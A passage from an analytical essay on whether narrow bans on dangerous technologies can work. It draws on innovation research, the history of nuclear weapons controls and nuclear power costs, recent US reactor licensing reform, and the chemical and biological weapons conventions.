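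Evidence from the drug industry suggests that new drugs rely heavily on known components. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, divided patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs combined known groups in a new way, and only 13 per cent introduced a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, cites a consistent finding about American patents in general, that fundamentally new building blocks now arrive much more slowly but the possible combinations are practically infinite.

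Teng then built a model of the industry and switched recombination off. Growth fell by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero, because new ingredients became ever harder to find. An authority that allowed basic discoveries but forbade people to combine them would therefore come close to imposing a general halt. The result does not show what happens when an authority forbids a single group, though chemists would probably have plenty of other combinations to try, judging by the 79 per cent. It also comes from one kind of medicine whose molecules are relatively simple.

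When technologies can be combined in many ways, people seeking the forbidden one benefit too. Each round of invention can create another route to it, like the one through E, and the authority must then choose between a larger loss and a leakier ban. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) go further with a model in which people merely combine or modify the goods around them. In this model, a very long period of slow change is followed "with probability one" by a takeoff. A ban on a few goods would not stop that process. The takeoff is certain only within the model, and it is a takeoff of technology in general, not the arrival of any particular weapon.

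### Where blocked researchers go

There is much less evidence about how often researchers have found a way around a blocked field than about how ideas spread between open fields. After Congress cut off federal funds, some stem-cell scientists turned to private money, but they did not have to find a different technology.

*A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* simulates inventors who search at random among technologies close to the best ones they already have. They sometimes reach a dead end, but this happens less often the further they look from existing practice, up to a point where looking further no longer speeds up innovation. If a ban adds obstacles to this search, it should do the most harm in industries that make only small changes to existing products, and the least where researchers are used to trying something quite different.

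*Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* extends the model by letting firms move to whichever region has made the most progress recently. Scientists would probably do something similar if an authority closed their field. This would limit the collateral loss, because they would use their skills in other useful work. It would also spread people who know the banned subject across neighbouring fields, where some of them might notice a new route to it. Whether that is a danger or an advantage depends on whether they report it.

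### Mapping the tree in advance

An authority that knew how all technologies depend on one another could choose bans that block very few harmless ones. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping these dependencies in a "tech tree", named after the charts in strategy games that show players which inventions lead to which. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as a largely random process and then relies on surveillance to deal with the results. Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies in advance and leave them undeveloped.

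Ćirković compares someone mapping how technologies depend on one another to a car mechanic. No mechanic remembers the specifications of all the tens of thousands of parts in a modern car, but a good one knows which groups of parts do what, how they are connected and which tend to fail. Ćirković thinks technology can always be mapped this way, because engineers develop, test and improve it in steps they can explain, usually starting from something that already exists. For technology that doesn't exist yet, he proposes using *exploratory engineering*, the study of what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. Forecasters could combine this with expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models that rank options under uncertainty, as one group has done for the aerospace industry.

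Ćirković considers the objection that the task is too complex. According to this objection, a technology that nobody has yet predicted probably has only a faint connection with present knowledge. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, the aviation pioneer Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and the computing pioneer John von Neumann concluded in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković therefore puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

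That seems backwards when the map is used to forbid research. The failed predictions show that pessimists can be wrong, but those by Wright and von Neumann also show that experts can misjudge the future of their own technology. The mapmaker also has a harder task than the mechanic, who works on a car that already exists, because some of the technologies on the map may not have been built yet.

*Innovation Network* offers some support for a coarse map of how technological fields depend on one another. Citation patterns between fields changed very little, with a correlation above 0.9 over ten years and above 0.8 over twenty. A planner in 1985 could therefore have predicted fairly accurately which fields would draw on electrical research in 1995, but not the resulting inventions.

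Forecasting particular inventions is harder. *A Context Similarity-Based Analysis of Countries' Technological Performance* describes the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the *adjacent possible*, the set of things that are one step beyond what people can do now. Each discovery changes this set, adding possibilities that nobody had thought of. The paper also reports an effective method for predicting imminent radical innovations. If the method works, an authority might be able to see one step ahead, which would help it notice a new route to a banned weapon but not plan bans for the next century.

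The NIH study is another reason to be modest about such predictions. Expert reviewers had placed the threatened grants in the bottom 40 per cent, but according to Times Higher Education, the drugs linked to them were no less valuable than the others. Those reviewers knew their fields well and were judging projects that were about to begin, whereas anyone mapping how technologies depend on one another would have to judge work that nobody has proposed.

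A good map of dangerous technologies might itself be dangerous, because it would direct people's search for new weapons. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that people seldom find new weapons by chance and instead rely on better understanding to guide the search. He gives the example of the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor, who told a journalist, in outline, how simple a crude bomb could be. A physicist who read the interview then designed one, though the design still needed plutonium oxide, which is very hard to get.

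Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most flames. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen, so one intense spark could set off a fire that consumed everything in its path. Hardly anyone there would suspect the danger before learning a good deal of chemistry, and the knowledge needed to identify it would also let anyone start the fire.

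The authority could keep its map secret, but then it would struggle to explain its bans. Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering a very easy way to make a nuclear bomb and asking colleagues not to publish anything that might lead to it. He would persuade few of them without giving a reason, but giving it would spread the idea. Secrecy would also make it harder to keep a ban narrow, because officials could justify adding a technology by citing a classified part of the map, and no outsider could check whether that part existed.

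### When a ban stays cheap

An authority does not need to know how all technologies depend on one another if it picks targets with simple links to other technologies. The least disruptive targets come at the end of a chain of discoveries, where little else builds on them. Nielsen gives leaded petrol and asbestos as examples of products that governments can ban without banning the basic research behind them. A ban on an early discovery would also take away everything people later made from it.

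However, a ban on a late technology alone, such as T, leaves many people close to achieving it. That is tolerable if the last step needs something rare, unlike Bostrom's imagined bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. The authority could try to remove those ingredients, but Bostrom observes that using metal is almost synonymous with civilisation. Removing glass would be more realistic, but people would lose every window, and pieces of glass would lie around the landscape for years. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which have few other uses and are difficult to produce. Restricting such an ingredient blocks every route that needs it, as restricting F does in the example.

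The number of routes matters most when the routes share no such ingredient, because the authority then has to block each one separately. The number is also the condition most likely to change after the ban begins, because work in permitted fields can open a new route, like the one through E in the example.

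## Nuclear weapons controls and the stagnation of nuclear power

Nuclear technology looks like a good candidate for a targeted ban, because every route to a bomb requires fissile material, which is scarce. But American companies almost stopped ordering nuclear power stations in the late 1970s, just as governments were tightening their controls on weapons. In his AI Impacts essay, Heninger treats this as evidence that one industry can stop while others carry on. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall treats it as part of a much wider stagnation. To judge between them, we need to know why the orders stopped, since weapons controls, safety rules and high prices could each explain it.

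### A world authority designed in 1946

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the US State Department released in March 1946, is the most detailed plan for a world authority with a narrow remit. It proposed that an international agency take over all the dangerous work in atomic energy and leave the rest to countries and companies. Five consultants wrote it for a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied many of the ideas.

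The consultants considered giving the agency a complete monopoly but thought it "would be hard to live under", because its restrictions would irritate people so much that they might stop supporting the security rules as well. Open competition in the safe areas would also keep the agency's experts in touch with outsiders and stop the agency from becoming too centralised.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into a weapon. An activity also counted as dangerous if subtle changes to the equipment would let it solve one of these problems. An activity was safe if, with very little supervision, it could not physically contribute to a bomb, whatever its operators wanted.

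| Activity | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | No military value |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, even from many reactors together |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe under supervision | Two or three years' work to turn stolen fuel into a few bombs |
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
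| Enriching uranium, or making and separating plutonium | Dangerous | Produces the explosive |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to the weapon |

*Denatured* material contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for a bomb but leaves it usable as fuel. Only the dangerous plants could make this fuel, and they would generate electricity while making it. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. The agency would therefore have owned about half of the world's atomic power, even though its designers had tried to keep its remit narrow.

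This need not have meant losing half of the electricity, because the agency would have run the dangerous plants itself, whereas a ban would have closed them. The consultants also wanted the agency to do research so that its staff would understand the technology well enough to recognise misuse.

The consultants warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed". Their own example was denaturing, since somebody might find a way to make a bomb from denatured material. Denaturing has worked well for uranium but badly for plutonium. In 1977 the US government disclosed that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they run, so an agency that applied the consultants' test might have had to take over most of them as well. Its scope would then have grown for a sound technical reason, not because officials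 wanted more power.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing stocks destroyed before any agreement on control.

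Neither government trusted the other to follow if it acted first. According to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the American secretary of state thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage and did not expect the Soviet Union to act rationally. Soviet scientists were already working on their own bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

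The failure is not good evidence against a narrow remit, because a world that already had a single authority would not face this problem. But Soviet officials also complained that an agency with its own mines and factories on their territory would interfere in their economy, which suggests that a remit its drafters consider narrow may seem broad to a country with uranium.

Governments settled for inspection instead of international ownership of nuclear facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on the materials that governments had declared. That year they discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and it took this failure to widen the controls. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved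 a stricter model agreement under which a country also reports on its uranium mines and some of its research, but each country could decide whether to accept it.

### Project Orion and the test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the clearest case of a weapons control that also restricted a peaceful technology. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty covers any weapons test "or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in Bille 2022). Narrower wording would have been easy to evade, because a device for digging a harbour is physically very similar to a bomb.

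These words also covered Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft that would eject nuclear bombs behind it and be pushed forward by the explosions. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who had worked on the project, explained in *Death of a Project* (1965) that a conventional rocket is limited by the speed at which it can eject gas, about 4 kilometres per second for a chemical rocket and 8 for one heated by a reactor. The starting weight roughly triples each time the required change of speed increases by that amount. For a change of 16 kilometres per second, the starting weight would be about 81 times the final weight with chemical rockets and 9 times with nuclear ones.

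Orion avoided this limit because the explosions took place outside the vehicle and the hot debris touched it too briefly to do much damage. Engineers designed in detail a ship that could take eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Nobody built one, but Dyson wrote that no one had seriously challenged the technical findings.

Orion was in political trouble long before the treaty. It began in 1958 with money from the Defense Department's research agency, which dropped it in 1960. The Air Force took over, but the law allowed it to pay only for military projects, so its officials had to invent military reasons for a trip to the planets, which their superiors did not believe. NASA showed no official interest until 1963, and in December 1964 it decided against supporting the project. The work ended the following month, after seven years and $10 million.

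Dyson blamed defence officials, NASA's leaders, the people who had campaigned for the test ban, and scientists elsewhere who took no interest in the project. He thought each group had good motives that had little to do with Orion. Most of the treaty's supporters had never heard of Orion. NASA's leaders feared that the public would imagine a shipload of bombs going off at once and destroying half of Florida.

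The treaty alone would have kept Orion from flying. Engineers had proposed launching it on a Saturn rocket and setting off the first bomb only in space, but the treaty covered space too. Still, the project probably ended for lack of money. One sponsor had left three years earlier, and no other agency wanted to pay for the next stage, which Dyson expected to cost a few billion dollars. Even with an exemption for spacecraft, Orion would very likely have ended at about the same time. The treaty mattered more later, because anyone who wanted to revive the idea would have had to change international law first.

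### Explosions for construction

The United States also studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. Its Plowshare programme carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. One in 1962 moved about 12 million tons of earth in the Nevada desert.

The treaty restricted this work but did not forbid it. A country could still explode a device underground if no radioactive debris crossed its borders, and the United States kept testing nuclear excavation until 1968. A new canal across Central America would have been much harder to reconcile with the treaty. However, a plan to blast a harbour in Alaska had already collapsed in 1962, the year before the treaty, after local people and biologists objected. The underground experiments to extract natural gas did release some gas, but it was slightly radioactive, and the programme never found customers for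 it.

| Project | Effect of the 1963 treaty | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | Ruled out every flight | No lasting sponsor, and fear of accidents |
| Canals and harbours | Ruled out blasts that spread debris across a border | Fallout, local opposition and doubtful savings |
| Releasing natural gas | Little, if the explosion stayed contained | Radioactive gas and poor economics |

The Soviet Union had signed the same treaty and still set off more than a hundred peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988, for purposes such as putting out gas fires and creating underground storage. The difference suggests demand mattered more than the treaty for most of these uses. A state that did not have to find paying customers or win over local voters could continue much longer.

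Exempting peaceful explosions was also dangerous. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian use. Any authority that wanted to allow useful explosions would have had to judge the intentions behind each one.

### Weapons controls and safety rules in the United States

India's nuclear explosion led to the main restriction that weapons policy placed on American nuclear power. President Ford and then President Carter stopped commercial reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel so that reactors can burn it. Carter also tried to cancel the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, a breeder designed to make more plutonium than it consumed. Congress kept funding the project until 1983, by which time its cost had risen greatly.

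The ban on reprocessing, a weapons control, also restricted civilian nuclear power, but the industry lost a technology that it would probably have struggled to sell anyway. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, and no company took up reprocessing on a commercial scale because fresh uranium cost less. France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union continued to work on breeder reactors but did not make them cheaper than ordinary reactors.

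The United States had also loosened its earlier controls. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear materials and the plants that made them, in some ways a stricter system than Lilienthal's group had proposed. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. The weapons programme continued, but officials no longer thought that protecting its secrets required the government to own the whole industry.

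Most American reactors run on slightly enriched uranium and do not need reprocessing. The rules that shaped their construction were mainly about accidents. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a body separate from weapons control, has licensed civilian reactors. It also checks that nuclear materials are secure, so the separation is not complete, but guarding fuel is a much smaller task than designing a building to survive a meltdown.

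Expectations of electricity demand fell before the worst accident. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts, but the share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Electricity use had been growing at about 7 per cent a year, which doubles it in ten years. Growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and at 3 per cent a year doubling takes more than twice as long. Companies that had ordered reactors to meet the faster growth no longer needed them all.

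In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations had already happened by then. They agree that the accident raised costs through stricter rules and longer, more expensive construction, but they think blaming it for the whole decline is a mistake.

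### What made the plants so expensive

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the largest survey of construction costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 per cent of all those ever built. It compares *overnight* costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, with no interest to pay. Costs had risen steeply in the United States, much less in many other countries, and had fallen in some places and periods. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Their survey drew a reply in another paper.

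American costs rose unevenly even after the Three Mile Island accident. In its summary of these figures, the Cato Institute puts the increase at 50 to 200 per cent for the 51 reactors finished after the accident. But the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the survey mentions a Florida reactor, St Lucie 2, that took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Its builders worked under the same federal regulator, so the rules cannot explain all of the difference between projects.

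Koomey and colleagues had three main objections to the survey. First, it left out interest, which hides the cost of delay. If a company borrows at 7 per cent and spends evenly, interest adds about 19 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 43 per cent to one that takes ten. Second, the French figures left out other costs, so that a programme costing €106 billion appeared to cost €73 billion. Third, the only country with steadily falling costs was South Korea, where the numbers came from the national utility and no independent auditor had checked them.

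These objections weaken the claim that costs don't have to rise, but the contrast between countries remains. The survey is therefore better evidence that America did unusually badly than that other countries did well.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines 107 American plants to find out why costs rose. Engineers usually expect costs to fall with experience, and measure this with a *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. Forecasters had assumed rates between 1 and 10 per cent. The actual rate was −115 per cent, which means that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

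Combining different designs could have hidden some savings, so the researchers looked separately at the four most common standard designs. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

They then divided the cost of a common type of plant into 61 categories and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. A government database from 1988 suggested that these costs rose because safety rules had multiplied and designs changed during construction to meet new requirements. Workers had to redo finished work, managers were preoccupied with inspections, and morale fell. The database does not list weapons controls as a cause.

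Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the effect of safety rules in one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They worked backwards from the increase in four steps:

1. They wrote the building's cost as a function of its dimensions, the prices of steel and concrete, wages, and how much material a worker could install in an hour.
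2. They calculated how much each of these variables had added to the cost.
3. They used patents, journal papers and surveys of workers to decide what had caused each change.
4. They added up the contributions of each cause.

Safety staff and inspectors who interrupted work on the site accounted for about 30 per cent of the increase. Research and redesign accounted for about another 30 per cent, and the rest came mostly from work becoming less efficient for other reasons, such as missing tools and materials. After 1987 the largest factor was a thicker steel shell, which a new cooling system required.

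The 30 per cent applies to the containment building, whose direct cost was only 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant, so it should not be read as regulation's share of all nuclear costs. The true figure for this building could be considerably higher, because safety also influenced the redesign and rules may have contributed to the confusion on building sites. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation was almost entirely to blame, and it offers even less support for the idea that weapons controls played a large role.

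### France, South Korea and China

South Korea is a useful test of whether weapons controls hold back nuclear power. It gave up a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and its agreement with the United States severely limited enrichment and reprocessing. It still built a large fleet of reactors, and its costs fell continuously if the Breakthrough Institute's figures are right. The country began by importing large foreign designs, and one utility has owned, designed and built the plants.

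France had nuclear weapons and faced fewer restrictions, but its success also seems to have come from how it organised construction. After the oil shock, the government committed to a large programme with one state-owned utility and a few standard designs. Nuclear power came to supply about 70 per cent of the country's electricity. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite earlier research that found French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of one model, although costs generally rose.

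France later lost much of this advantage. Its most recent reactor, Flamanville 3, cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt before interest, according to the Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025). In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of a Chinese plant has halved since 2000. They attribute this to standard designs, local suppliers, coordinated regulation and stable long-term policies. China also has nuclear weapons, so it is a weaker test of weapons controls than South Korea, but it is good evidence that costs need not rise.

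Research on new reactor designs spread to other countries less than construction did. AI Impacts notes that the countries still building reactors use types developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat, while its American predecessor produced 7 in the 1960s. One country's retreat may therefore have slowed invention everywhere, even though others could copy existing designs and make them cheaper. If a single authority controlled the technology worldwide and retreated from it, no other country could continue even that work.

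### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany shows how quickly alarm over an accident can make a temporary shutdown permanent. In 2010 its government granted the country's reactors an average extension of 12 years. In March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut, and they never reopened. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close the rest in stages by 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023, a few months late because of a shortage of Russian gas.

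Matthew Barnett cited this moratorium as a precedent for a temporary AI ban becoming indefinite. The example is less clear-cut than it sounds, because an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, after decades of protest, and the 2010 extension had been unpopular. The accident led Germany to return to its previous policy and bring the end forward. A pause in an industry with broad public support might have gone differently.

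The closure was also limited to part of one industry. Research reactors and a uranium enrichment plant at Gronau continued to operate, although enrichment is much closer to making a bomb than generating electricity is. German supporters of the phase-out were mostly worried about accidents and waste. Coal plants replaced part of the lost electricity, at least at first, and their pollution shortens lives, so the side effects included harm to people's health as well as financial losses.

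### Hall's case for a wider stagnation

According to *The World Forager Elite*, Hall argued in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018, that a change in American attitudes produced a wave of reluctance and regulation that killed both nuclear power and new kinds of aircraft. Hall emphasised energy use per American, which had risen for generations but stopped growing in the 1970s. The mid-century predictions that failed, such as flying cars, were mostly the ones that needed a lot of energy.

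Growth in US output per hour of work did slow at about that time, from nearly 3 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 to about half that over the next two decades. But average income per person, after inflation, more than doubled between 1978 and 2023, and personal computers, the internet, gene sequencing and modern AI emerged in the same period.

France is a difficult case for Hall's argument. It built the reactors that America did not, but its productivity growth also slowed sharply after 1973. A shortage of nuclear power cannot be the main explanation for a slowdown that happened in both countries, although France might have suffered from the lack of American inventions that cheap energy would have encouraged.

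The direct loss from expensive electricity also seems too small. Americans spend roughly 2 per cent of their national income on electricity, so if nuclear power had halved the price, they would have saved about 1 per cent of that income, less than the economy grows in an ordinary year. Hall could answer that the important losses are things nobody tried to build because energy was too expensive. That may be true, but it is very hard to test, and we have evidence only for the smaller loss.

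Even if Hall were right about the stagnation, his thesis would not show that weapons controls spread to other technologies. He blames a general change in attitudes, and people who had become more afraid of technology could have restricted reactors and aircraft separately. Fear of the bomb may well have made people more afraid of reactors. Hanson also suggests that the major powers may have put pressure on other countries' nuclear power programmes because the technology is so close to weapons. South Korea and other countries did face such pressure, but it was directed mainly at enrichment and reprocessing, and many of these countries still bought reactors.

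### Licensing reform since 2024

American nuclear regulation has recently started to loosen, about fifty years after the NRC began work. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reform itself and meet fixed deadlines. Politicians imposed these changes on the agency at a time when demand for electricity was rising again.

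In March 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of a commercial reactor for the first time in nearly a decade. The plant, in Wyoming, was designed by TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded. Its technical review took less than 18 months, nine months faster than planned, according to POWER Magazine. Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) reports that the agency approved a 300-megawatt reactor in September after a 14-month review. The Tennessee Valley Authority will build it at Clinch River, where the breeder reactor would have stood. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) describes a third permit, issued in November, for four small gas-cooled reactors at a chemical site in Texas.

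These permits allow construction, but each plant still needs a licence to operate. The last large reactors completed in the United States were two at Vogtle in Georgia, which started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. Smaller experiments have moved faster. World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026) reports that by 4 July 2026 four very small reactors had achieved a sustained chain reaction under the Energy Department's authority, outside the usual NRC process. The Department of Energy (2026) explained that the fourth was a demonstration at zero power, so it produced no useful electricity.

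So far the NRC has mostly changed its procedures. Under a rule it completed in October, most contested hearings should finish in about a year, whereas some used to take several. The standards for a licence stay the same (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the agency also limited its independent safety committee's work to new designs and significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). In July it had proposed a much larger overhaul, in a 553-page document that Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought might be the most important in a generation.

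Strict regulation can therefore be loosened, but in this case it took half a century, and faster permits may not make reactors cheap again. TerraPower's chief executive told Energy Connects that the company's tenth plant needs to cost half as much as its first. That implies a learning rate, or fall in cost with each doubling of the number built, of about 19 per cent. This is nearly twice the most optimistic forecast collected by Eash-Gates and colleagues. The historical US rate was −115 per cent, meaning that costs rose as more plants were built.

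The new designs may also reopen the question that Lilienthal's group tried to settle. The reactors in Wyoming and Texas need uranium enriched to 5 to 20 per cent, whereas most existing plants use less than 5 per cent. This fuel is below the level that governments treat as directly useful for weapons, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade has already been done. If companies produce it in large quantities, inspectors will have to keep a closer watch on a part of the industry that used to worry them much less.

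## Policing dual-use research in chemistry, biology and cryptography

Inspectors can guard highly enriched uranium because very few people need it. Most dangerous research has no such ingredient. A vaccine company and a weapons programme may use the same equipment and hire people with the same training, so an authority looking for the weapons programme may have to inspect vaccine companies too. Joy made the general point in his *Wired* essay, writing that the difficulty of verifying a ban is "directly proportional to the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities".

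Joy thought nuclear weapons had been easier to control. In 1945 their military and commercial uses were reasonably separable, governments could keep weapons research inside national laboratories, and tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. Military and commercial uses are harder to separate in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because companies pursue these technologies for profit. Joy expected a ban on them to require inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and online as well as in laboratories. People would lose some privacy, companies would lose some of their secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report colleagues.

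An example with invented numbers shows why the rule matters. Suppose that ten of the world's 100,000 biology laboratories are secretly making weapons, and that inspectors catch 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories but wrongly accuse 1 per cent of the innocent ones. They would catch nine of the ten but also accuse about 1,000 innocent laboratories, so fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be correct. If the signs of guilt were clear enough that inspectors wrongly accused only 0.01 per cent of innocent laboratories, nearly half of the accusations would be correct. If inspectors had only 50 uranium plants to visit, they would usually accuse nobody wrongly, even with the 1 per cent error rate.

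### How a phosgene factory stays legal

Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, but manufacturers now use millions of tonnes of it a year to make foam and plastics. Banning it outright would have shut down a large civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in effect since 1997, therefore bans toxic chemicals based on their intended use. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds a type and quantity that suits that purpose. This test also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

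Inspectors cannot see what a chemical is intended for, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and sets weights above which a site must report its work or accept inspections.

| Group | Example | Ordinary use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none beyond research and testing protective equipment | A country may hold no more than one tonne of all these chemicals together |
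| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Report above 1 tonne a year, inspections above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Foam and plastics | Report above 30 tonnes a year, inspections above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Most of the chemical industry | Report above 200 tonnes a year, with occasional inspections |

The owner of a phosgene factory reports its output to the national government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If the site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, inspectors may visit. They give at least five days' notice, normally stay a day at most, and check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They do not trace each tonne to its buyer, and the company can change its products without their approval.

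This arrangement supervises a whole industry, but very lightly. In a normal year before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors visited about 240 of the several thousand industrial sites open to inspection. The thresholds make sense because an army needs chemical weapons in bulk, and bulk production is hard to pass off as research.

The costs to industry seem to have been small. American chemical manufacturers helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. They estimated that staying out could cost them $600 million a year in exports, since members restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. That was a lobbying figure, but the manufacturers' support for the convention suggests that they did not expect its inspections to do them serious harm.

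Laboratories need tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, to test seafood and for medical diagnosis. But saxitoxin is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required countries to give 30 days' notice before sending any Schedule 1 chemical abroad. In 1999 the members dropped the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams. They fixed the problem within about two years, which is a small counterexample to the idea that rules never loosen.

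The convention has been much less successful at stopping governments that were willing to break it. Syria joined in 2013, and its forces later attacked people with chlorine, which is not on any of the schedules because it is so widely used, for example to disinfect water. The attacks were still illegal because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain blamed Russia, which had declared in 2017 that its entire stockpile was destroyed. Members responded in 2019 by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first addition to the schedules since the convention took effect. The ban had always covered these agents, but countries now had to declare them.

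Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years. A sole authority would not need a government to take the diplomatic risk of requesting an inspection, but it would still have to decide where to look.

### The same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, uses almost the same test. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But the treaty has no schedules, thresholds or inspections.

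The drafters could not simply have copied the chemical thresholds, because a few bacteria can grow into a tonne in an ordinary fermentation tank, whereas a tonne of nerve agent requires a tonne of ingredients. A small sample is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory is not making weapons. The presence of dangerous germs does little to show that it is, since vaccine research also requires them.

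The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, yet it expanded its own weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people living or working downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

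A programme of that size remained largely hidden for about fifteen years, and an accident and a defector did more to expose it than any method of verification. Joy's hope that scientists would report forbidden work therefore looks sensible, though Pasechnik had to leave his country to do so.

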